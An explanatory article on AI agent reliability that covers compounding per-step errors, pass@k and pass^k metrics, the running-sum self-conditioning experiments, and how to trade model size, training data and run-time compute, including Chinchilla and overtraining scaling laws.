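# Larger models, more training data or better checks at run time: what makes AI agents more dependable

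## Ways to make an AI agent more dependable, and how dependability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It calls a tool such as a search engine, a database or a code editor, reads the result, and chooses the next call until it has finished the task. Agents write software, answer customers and book travel. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own course, and "workflow" for systems that follow a path a programmer has set in code. Developers may not know in advance how many steps an agent will take. Anthropic warns that this autonomy brings higher costs and a risk of compounding errors.

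A developer who wants an agent to fail less often can train a larger model, train the model on more or better data, or leave the model unchanged and spend more at run time on longer thinking, repeated attempts, checks on the work, faithful serving, or monitoring. These options compete for the same money and hardware. Comparing them requires measures of dependability and cost, both of which involve simple arithmetic.

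### Why errors compound over dependent steps

An agent that books a flight searches, checks each result against the traveller's dates and baggage, applies a discount, picks a fare and pays. Each step builds on the ones before, so an agent that misreads a date early on will pay for the wrong flight even if it carries out every later step correctly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). They hypothesize that a model with a perfect plan and all the knowledge it needs will still make mistakes in execution if the task is long enough.

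Let p be the per-step accuracy, the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. The agent gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. The horizon length is the number of steps the agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives this length as t = ln(s)/ln(p).

At 99% per-step accuracy, an agent gets through about 69 steps before its chance of a clean run falls to one half. If the user wants success four times in five, the limit is 22 steps. At 99.9% the two figures become about 693 and 223. (Sinha and colleagues round up, because they define the horizon as the first step at which success drops below the threshold, so on their convention the 80% figures are 23 and 224.)

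| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When accuracy is high, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times longer. Percentage points of accuracy are therefore a poor guide to what an investment is worth. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the 50% horizon, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35. A test of short questions would show the same one-point gain in both cases. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress can appear to flatten out on short tasks while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing.

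Across each row of the table, the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon at every accuracy, and a user who wants 99% success from an agent with 99.9% per-step accuracy can trust it with only ten steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same law to minutes of human working time instead of steps, although *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success curves alone cannot show whether the failure rate stays constant during a task, as the law assumes.

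The formula assumes that per-step accuracy is constant and errors are independent, so neither the length of the run nor an earlier mistake changes the odds at the next step. It also assumes that the agent never recovers, so a single wrong step means a failed task. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions for illustration only, and report in the same paper that step accuracy falls as a run goes on. The no-recovery assumption is also too strict for many tasks. A coding agent can rewrite a function that fails its tests and lose only time, though an agent that has already paid for the wrong flight may be unable to undo the mistake.

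Errors that lead to further errors make the true horizon shorter than the formula predicts, and recovery makes it longer. Suppose a check catches nine in ten wrong steps and the agent repairs every one it catches. The rate of uncorrected errors drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693 with no change to the model. The cases in the following sections test whether real checks and real agents come close to these rates of detection and repair.

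### One success in k attempts, or k successes in a row

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and score the runs in two ways. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark of simulated customer service. pass@k is older and comes from code generation, where automated tests can pick the one working program from many attempts.

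If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%.

Success rates compound across tasks the same way they compound across steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 22-step task about 80% of the time. Its chance of completing five such tasks in a row is about 33%, whether calculated from the five tasks (0.8^5) or from their 110 steps (0.99^110).

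Someone who can choose among the attempts may reasonably use pass@k. A programmer who asks for five versions of a function and keeps the one that works loses little from the other four. An unattended agent usually gets one attempt per customer, and whatever it does is final. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in terms of autonomy. A person who reviews an assistant's output can catch mistakes before they take effect, but an unattended workflow has no such check. An agent that gets nine tasks in ten right, with no warning about the tenth, can therefore suit the reviewer well and still be too risky to leave alone. pass^k is closer to what the user of an unattended agent needs, but it measures repeated attempts at one task, while a real queue holds many different ones. It also covers only consistency, which is one part of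 reliability as the paper understands it. The others are robustness to changed conditions, failures that a user can foresee, and limits on the harm that a failure does.

Both formulas can be wrong when p is an average over a benchmark. If an agent always completes four of five tasks and never completes the fifth, its average success rate is 80%, but pass@5 and pass^5 are also 80%, because repetition changes nothing. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, show that putting the average into the pass@k formula overstates pass@k when tasks differ in difficulty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the opposite error for pass^k, whose true value is higher than p^k when attempts at the same case share any factor that varies from case to case. If an agent always fails at the same task, users can learn to give that task to a person, but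 they can't do this when failures could occur on any task.

Evaluators avoid the problem by counting successes within each task. If an agent succeeded in 8 of 10 recorded runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^2 for that task as the share of all possible pairs of runs in which both succeeded, which is 28 of 45, or 62%. They then average over tasks. This method requires repeated runs, but according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the success rate of a single attempt, too often from one run of the benchmark.

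### What training costs

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is the usual symbol for how many there are. Training tokens are the word pieces in the text used to train the model, and D is their number. Developers increase N or D in the hope that the model will make fewer mistakes at each step, which means a higher p.

A model performs about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict one token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives this as the reason for the standard estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, or 6ND for a training run with N parameters and D tokens. Using the finished model requires only the prediction, which takes about 2N operations per generated token.

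In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) add the computation used to train a model to the computation used to run it. Training takes 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model takes 2N operations for every token it reads or writes. A larger model therefore needs more computation for training and for every later task, whereas more training data adds computation only during training. Whatever the model's size, running it has taken as much computation as training it once users have put three times as many tokens through it as it was trained on.

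These rough estimates leave out the extra computation needed to relate each token to a long context, and agent runs often have long contexts. For models that use only part of their weights on each token, N should include only the weights used for that token. The formula also doesn't account for data quality. A developer can spend heavily on choosing or writing better training text without changing N or D.

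### What a developer can buy at run time

Every agent already has some run-time machinery in its scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, roles and a control loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent evaluation tests the scaffold and model together, so a comparison between two models means little if the scaffold also changed. A developer can extend the scaffold with more tools, a longer memory or additional agents that divide the work.

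With longer thinking, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it acts, which takes about 2N operations per extra token. With repeated attempts, the agent runs a step or a whole task several times and keeps one result, such as the majority answer; k attempts take about k times as much computation as one. A check passes the result to a verifier, which is a test, program or model that accepts or rejects a proposed answer or step. Faithful serving protects serving integrity, the property that the deployed system computes what the trained model should compute. A monitor is a system that watches the agent's actions during a run and can flag or stop them.

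Verifiers matter more than their place in such a list suggests, because they turn pass@k into something a user can rely on. If the agent with an 80% success rate makes up to five attempts, stopping when a verifier accepts a result, the user receives a correct result 99.97% of the time and the agent needs only 1.25 attempts on average. This assumes that the attempts are independent and the verifier never errs. If the verifier instead accepts one wrong result in ten, while still accepting every correct one, each attempt has an 80% chance of producing an accepted correct result and a 2% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. About 97.6% of accepted results are then correct, and allowing more retries doesn't raise that share. Rejecting correct results is less serious, since it mostly leads to more attempts. Retrying doesn't work, however, if a failed attempt has already sent an email or charged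 a card.

Some tasks have no good verifier. Anthropic compares two kinds of verifier in the context of evaluation, where the same tools grade finished work. It says that checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form, while a model used as a judge can handle open-ended answers but gives varying verdicts and needs calibration against human judgement.

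Serving integrity is easy to overlook because it is separate from the model's training and the agent's design. The same weights can give different outputs for the same input, even with random sampling turned off. Rabanser and colleagues list several causes, including floating-point rounding, which depends on the order of operations, and changes in how a busy server groups requests. Serving integrity also covers faults in the serving software, which a better-trained model does not protect against.

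A monitor does a different job from a verifier. It can limit the damage an agent does, but it may not raise the success rate at all, since an agent that is stopped just before it deletes a database has still not finished its task. Anthropic's guide describes a similar but simpler setup, in which one copy of a model handles users' requests while another screens them for inappropriate content.

Different people also pay for training and run-time measures, and at different times. A developer pays for training once, and all users share the result, while run-time measures add a cost to every task. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, doubling the training data would add 8.4 × 10^22 operations. Giving the agent another 100,000 tokens of thinking and checking adds 1.4 × 10^15 operations per task, so the run-time measure uses less compute in total until users have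 run about 60 million tasks, and more after that. An operator who rents a model from someone else can usually choose only run-time measures, but can vary them by task, such as five attempts and a check for a payment and a single pass for an email draft.

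## The running-sum experiment: larger models and longer thinking

The formula for horizon length assumes that per-step accuracy stays constant during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires only looking up numbers and adding them. They also used the task to measure what larger models and longer thinking each contribute, and to find out why accuracy falls as a run goes on.

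### The task and the models

At the start of a conversation, the model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter English words an integer from −99 to 99. In each turn, it then gets one or more of these words, and it must look up their values, add them to a running total and reply with the new total. If "river" is 42 and "chair" is −17, and the two words arrive in that order in separate turns, the correct replies are 42 and then 25. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the words in each turn determine what it has to do next, so it doesn't have to plan.

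The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updated its previous total correctly at that turn, whether or not the previous total was right. A model that replies 43 to "river" and 26 to "chair" has failed the task, but its second turn counts as correct. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new mistakes more often, not just carrying an old one forward.

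The main comparison covered Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model worked through the same 100 sequences, one word per turn, and had to reply with only the total, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers used released models rather than training their own, so the sizes may differ in training as well as in parameter count.

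### Larger models last for more turns

All the models except the two with 4 billion parameters got the first step right almost every time. A single-step test would therefore have shown little difference between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Over many turns the difference became clear, and in both families the larger models lasted much longer before their task accuracy fell below one half.

Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of them, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the horizon formula, a model with a constant per-step accuracy of 95.5% would reach 50% after about 15 turns. First-step accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how long a run a model could manage.

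In separate tests, models looked up values or added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs. When they had to add a given number to their own previous total, accuracy slowly declined, and it fell faster when they also had to look the number up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the total up to date while doing something else. Part of the measured gap between models comes from formatting failures, which the researchers counted as errors. Around a tenth of replies broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B broke it more often because it tried to write out the sum inside the answer field.

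The benefit of size didn't appear to shrink as the models grew, though the researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. The extra turns require more computation, since a model with 32 billion parameters needs about eight times as much per token as one with 4 billion.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found a similar benefit from larger models on another task, using the same four sizes of Qwen3, again without thinking. The model processes 400 records, and its tasks include noticing when a record's code has appeared before and raising a counter by one at each step. After step 173, first recognition errors occurred at a rate of about 13 per thousand steps for the 8-billion-parameter model, 1.6 for the 14-billion model and 0.5 for the 32-billion model. With 20 runs per size, the difference between the two largest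 could be chance. Size was less clearly useful for the counter. The 4-billion model got it wrong in 14 of 20 runs, the 8- and 14-billion models in none, and the 32-billion model in two.

### Long contexts and self-conditioning

Turn accuracy in the running-sum task fell as the runs went on. One possible reason is that models perform worse with a long context, whatever it contains. Another is that a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. In an ordinary run, the context grows while mistakes accumulate, so the two explanations can't be separated from that run alone.

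The researchers separated the effect of context length from the effect of earlier mistakes by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what fraction of these replies would be wrong and measured turn accuracy at a fixed point, such as turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, a fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the context. If the length stays fixed and accuracy falls as the share of wrong replies rises, the wrong replies are the cause.

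Both effects appeared. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, but larger models lost less. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, remained nearly perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in these very large models. Increasing model size therefore largely solved the problem of length, at least for 100 turns of this task, but not self-conditioning. Larger models still have an advantage in practice, because they make their first mistake later and so have fewer mistakes in their context.

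Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the way language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting a likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and larger models are better at this. That would explain why size doesn't help, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

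Turning on thinking did remove the effect. Qwen3 models were then just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier reply in the history was wrong. This may be because they learned to think through reinforcement learning. It rewards correct results, so it may train a model to produce the right answer more than a likely continuation. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, was not enough, as Gemma3 models still made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

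An earlier mistake can also make later answers wrong even when the model makes no new mistakes. Serval changed the counter in one of Qwen3-8B's replies to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Under the running-sum experiment's definition, all the later turns would be correct, because the model added one to the previous number each time. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

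Serval then made the task harder by putting irrelevant text before every message. The model lost count in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when each message also included the reminder. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. However, the experimenter supplied the true count, so a working agent would need a program that keeps the count outside the model. Such a program costs little compared with a larger model when it only has to keep a count, but one that keeps track of a half-finished research report is harder to write.

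Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and found agents repeating an earlier mistake in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These figures are weaker evidence than the results from altered histories, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it doesn't know how to do the task, and that would look much the same in the record.

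### Self-checks, shorter histories and majority votes

To see whether catching old mistakes would prevent new ones, Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models using chain-of-thought prompting did better at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on barely improved. They often got the check wrong, sometimes through arithmetic mistakes in the recalculation. This kind of check is another long calculation by the same model, so it is much less reliable than a program that adds up the numbers.

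Removing old turns from the context worked better. When the researchers kept only the most recent turns, Gemma3-12B lasted longer the fewer they kept. This also saves computation. The running sum suits this method unusually well, because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past. But an agent fixing a program may need an error message from 50 steps earlier, and other studies have found that shortening the context can hurt performance.

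*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) gives an example of such harm. In its experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight thinking model from OpenAI, used 196 dependent tool calls to compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a text into a 32-digit fingerprint. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to make the calls in order and carry four large numbers from one to the next. When its reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the context, the model could complete the procedure correctly. Without that reasoning, it usually started looping or gave up within the first 24 calls.

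The Qwen3 models did well on the running-sum task without their earlier reasoning. The results probably differ because an MD5 run requires the model to keep track of its place in a long procedure, not just one total. The models in the two tasks also come from different developers, who may have trained them with different kinds of content in their context.

The MD5 result shows that a thinking model can carry exact information through almost 200 steps, but not that it does so dependably. Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs through the same provider produced no fingerprint. Counting all of these as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, although some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. If the steps are independent, a 62% success rate over 196 calls implies about 99.75% accuracy per call, and a 20% rate implies about 99.2%.

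Repeated attempts helped least on the running sum. Sinha and colleagues sampled several direct answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn and took the most common one, using about as many tokens as the same model would need for chain-of-thought reasoning. Voting did only slightly better than a single answer, and worse than both chain-of-thought reasoning and a larger model that answered directly.

A majority vote can correct occasional slips, but only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. When a model must look up two numbers and add both without writing anything down, it may rarely reach the right total, and more samples then mostly produce more wrong answers. Voting can work much better when a scaffold breaks the task into steps that the model nearly always gets right.

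### How much work fits into one turn

Most agents have to do more in a turn than look up one number. With two words per turn, every Qwen3 and Gemma3 model failed when it had to answer directly. All of them succeeded when the Qwen3 models could think and the Gemma3 models could use chain-of-thought reasoning. So a model with 4 billion parameters that wrote out its work did better than one with 32 billion that didn't. At ten words per turn, the larger models lasted longer even when all of them wrote out their reasoning.

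Sinha and colleagues also measured the largest number of words a model could process in a single turn and still get the final sum right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, couldn't process more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, processed more than 100. This is the paper's most direct evidence of the value of thinking at this scale, because DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are about the same size.

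The table gives the results for the leading commercial models of 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Its last column gives the constant error rate that would produce the same result, calculated with the horizon formula.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
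| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in per-step accuracy, yet one could add up 18 times as many numbers as the other. The formula is only a rough guide here, since a thinking model can notice and correct a mistake before it replies. The researchers also ran each of these models only 20 to 50 times because of the cost. All four models have successors, so the results show how the models differed in 2025 rather than what current models can do.

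This test can't separate the effects of size and thinking among the commercial models, because they also differ in training and design. It also has a theoretical weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. Numbers can in principle be added in parallel rather than one after another, so a future model might learn to sum them without any written reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, whose products are harder to compute in parallel. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two matrices, while models that wrote out their reasoning could multiply many more.

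Longer thinking helps with sums because the model already has all the numbers, but it may do little for a decision that depends on facts the agent will only discover later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested two newer OpenAI models on choices between ways of continuing a long task. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest about the choices they most often got wrong, where the deciding evidence appeared only in the later work.

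### Search and coding tasks of different lengths

The running sum leaves out most of what makes agent work difficult, including planning, unfamiliar tools and incomplete information. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same four sizes of Qwen3 as agents on 753 search and coding tasks. Three experts had timed how long the tasks take a person, from a few seconds to an hour. Each agent had one attempt at each task.

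On tasks that take a person up to six seconds, the 4-billion agent's success rate was 87% of the 32-billion agent's in search and 92% in coding. On tasks that take between 12.5 minutes and an hour, those figures fell to 25% and 17%. The 32-billion agent also failed most of these long tasks. The published percentages imply that it completed 4 of 32 in search and 18 of 79 in coding, compared with 1 and 3 for the 4-billion agent.

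In these results, as in the running-sum experiment, most of the benefit of size is not visible on short tasks. The results don't show that better execution is the reason. The long tasks came largely from different, harder benchmarks than the short ones, and a larger model may do better on them because it knows more or plans better. Newer, much stronger models also do worse on longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes.

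According to Alazraki and colleagues, the smallest agent cost $0.05 per million tokens and the largest $0.36. The larger agent didn't use fewer tokens on long tasks. If both use the same number, the smallest agent is slightly cheaper per solved task, even on the long coding tasks, because it costs about a seventh as much and solves a sixth as many. That saving is only useful to someone who can pick out 3 correct results among 79. For an unattended agent without a good verifier, the larger model is clearly the better choice on such tasks.

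A developer can also choose a model for each task. In the auction method of Alazraki and colleagues, every agent first writes a short plan. The system estimates each plan's cost from its length and the agent's price, and its value from scores given by all four agents and a statistical measure of how varied its wording is. The plan with the best balance of value and cost wins provisionally. Cheaper agents may then revise their plans after seeing examples of winning and losing plans for similar past tasks. Only the final winner carries out the task. Planning and scoring add less than 1% to the cost of an average task.

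| Time a person needs | Search: 32-billion agent alone | Search: auction | Coding: 32-billion agent alone | Coding: auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6 seconds | 87.5% | 91.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 6–30 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| 30 seconds–2.5 minutes | 68.8% | 73.5% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| 2.5–12.5 minutes | 32.9% | 37.1% | 27.2% | 30.4% |
| 12.5–60 minutes | 12.5% | 16.3% | 22.8% | 26.1% |
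| All tasks | 63.8% | 67.3% | 58.4% | 61.1% |

The auction gave the largest agent 52% fewer tasks and cut the average price per token by 42% in search and 25% in coding. The total cost falls by the same percentages only if the number of tokens stays about the same. Accuracy improved only slightly, by about one more solved task out of 32 for the longest search tasks, so the saving is a stronger argument for the method than the accuracy.

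Other ways of assigning the tasks did worse. One method chose an agent by comparing the task description with earlier tasks. It cut the price of coding by more than two thirds, but on the longest coding tasks its success rate was 6.3%, against 22.8% for the largest agent alone. FrugalGPT, which runs one agent after another until a trained model accepts a result, solved 50.4% of all coding tasks at $0.57 per million tokens, while the largest agent alone solved 58.4% at $0.36. Alazraki and colleagues attribute FrugalGPT's poor result partly to the trained model, which had trouble judging the outcome of long runs.

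## Splitting one compute budget among parameters, training tokens and repeated samples

Alazraki and colleagues compared agents built on finished models, so each agent's price and ability were fixed. A developer who hasn't trained a model yet can still choose between training a large model and using the same amount of computation to train a smaller one on more text. The smaller model can then make more attempts at each task with the same computation. The first widely used formula for the best split considered only training. Later formulas added the computation needed to serve users, and then the benefit of repeated attempts.

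### The Chinchilla law of 2022

Until 2022, developers mostly spent extra computation on larger models and kept the training text at about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that habit by training over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They measured quality by loss, the average of −ln(p) over a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The final loss of a training run came close to this formula:

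loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants come from fitting the formula to the training runs.

With the training budget 6ND fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens. At the best split, a small shift in either direction raises one term of the loss as much as it lowers the other, so a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. If the exponents a and b are equal, then D/N = (B/A)^(1/a), and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives exponents of about 0.35 and a B about 2.85 times A, which produce the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

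Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also needed only a quarter as much computation per token to run.

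These were the only two comparable runs at that size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other researchers also found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, but that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the ratio of 20 as a calibration from real training runs rather than an exact result of the fitted constants.

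### Adding the cost of use

The Chinchilla law gives the model size and number of training tokens that minimize loss for a fixed training budget. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least computation for training and use combined. Using a model takes more total computation than training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or 42 million agent runs of 100,000 tokens each.

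The more use a developer expects, the smaller the model that reaches a given quality with the least total computation, and the more data it is trained on. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data would save 17% of the total computation. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model with 2.84 times the training data, which saves 28%. To choose the right size, the developer has to predict demand before training starts.

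These savings depend on small models continuing to improve well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. Loss kept falling, but each further improvement needed far more text than the last. A formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of the extra text.

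Use can overtake training much sooner when both are measured in money. In the cost scenario of Sardana and colleagues, training uses 50% of the hardware's arithmetic capacity, while generating text uses only 1%, because a model writes its tokens one after another and memory can't supply the weights fast enough. At equal hardware prices, generating 84 billion tokens with Chinchilla would cost as much as training it. Reading a prompt uses the hardware about as efficiently as training does, so an agent that mostly reads tool results would reach that point later than one that mostly writes.

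### Ten attempts for the price of one

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training Chinchilla, but running it takes a tenth as much compute per token.

| | 70 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 2,000 |
| Operations to train | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
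| Operations per token of use | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| Use that costs as much as training | 4.2 trillion tokens | 42 trillion tokens |
| Predicted loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| Predicted loss, constants of Sardana and colleagues | 1.99 | 2.12 |

The last two rows are calculated by putting published constants into the loss formula. The two groups trained on different text, so the absolute values aren't comparable, but the gap between the models is still informative. It is about 0.02 with the original constants and 0.12 with those that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs, including the heavily overtrained ones. Both gaps are extrapolations, and the second extends far beyond the largest model used in the fit, which had 6 billion parameters. Even so, choosing the smaller model could raise the loss by several times as much as the original law predicts.

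Repeated attempts can make up for a much weaker model if someone can pick out the right result. If a larger model completes a task half the time, a smaller one with a 6.7% success rate per attempt has the same chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and the tasks are equally difficult.

Sardana and colleagues counted a single pass per request, so their calculation leaves this benefit out. Roberts and colleagues included it in what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. The first of their two methods adds a term for the number of attempts, k:

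loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

Loss now means the average of −ln(pass@k) over a set of questions. More attempts shrink the last term, just as more parameters and tokens shrink the others. With one attempt, G becomes part of the constant E, and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

The second method predicts pass@k itself. It uses the loss that the Chinchilla law gives for a particular N and D to estimate the average success rate per attempt and how much that rate varies between questions. It models the rates with a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The variation has a large effect on pass@k. Suppose the average rate is 20% and the rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8, so that many questions are nearly hopeless and a few nearly certain. Then pass@10 is 46%, compared with 89% if every question had a success rate of exactly 20%.

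Both methods are subject to two fixed limits, one on training operations, 6ND, and one on operations per answer token across all k attempts, 2Nk. A limit of 140 billion operations per answer token allows one attempt with a 70-billion-parameter model, ten with a 7-billion-parameter model or 200 with a 350-million-parameter model. Adding parameters therefore reduces the number of attempts as well as the number of training tokens, which moves the optimum towards smaller models.

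Because the two limits are separate, a developer can't use the laws to decide how to divide money between training and use. That depends on how many tasks the model will handle, which Sardana and colleagues include but Roberts and colleagues leave out. This number matters because, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a better model can be cheap per query if it will answer billions of queries, while heavy computation on each query can make sense for a few valuable ones.

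### How far the optimum moves

Roberts and colleagues fitted both methods to 106 models with between 5 and 901 million parameters and between roughly 50 million and 120 billion training tokens. They took 85 of the models from an earlier study of the Chinchilla law and trained 21 overtrained ones themselves. The eight test tasks were short. One was to predict the last word of a passage, three consisted of school-level science questions, and four were sets of 1,000 simple completions written by language models, such as naming the capital of Egypt.

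At every training budget, the optimal model is much smaller and trained on much more text under both methods than under the Chinchilla law. The shift is larger with the second method. The forecasts remain far above 20 tokens per parameter when extended to training budgets of up to 10^25 operations.

Developers had already moved in this direction to make their models cheap to run. Meta's Llama 2 7B had about 290 training tokens per parameter, and its Llama 3 8B had about 1,900. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts gave a more extreme example, Liquid AI's LFM2.5-350M, which has 350 million parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. The model falls close to the forecast, but this shows only that one company made a choice similar to the one the laws favour. Showing that the choice was good would require comparing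 the model with a larger one trained with the same amount of computation.

The researchers did make such comparisons at small scale. They first fitted the laws to only the 85 older models and predicted the results of the new, overtrained ones. The first method had a relative error of 2.8% and the second 8.4%. Both methods' predictions were somewhat too optimistic, much as Sardana and colleagues had found for the Chinchilla law.

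The table compares the best overtrained model on each task with the one that was optimal under the Chinchilla law, at equal training and inference budgets. It shows four of the eight tasks, and the results for two of them after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). In the version of fine-tuning shown here, the models learned only from the answers, not from the text of the questions.

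| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| SciQ after fine-tuning | 66.8% (84 million) | 57.6% (347 million) |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
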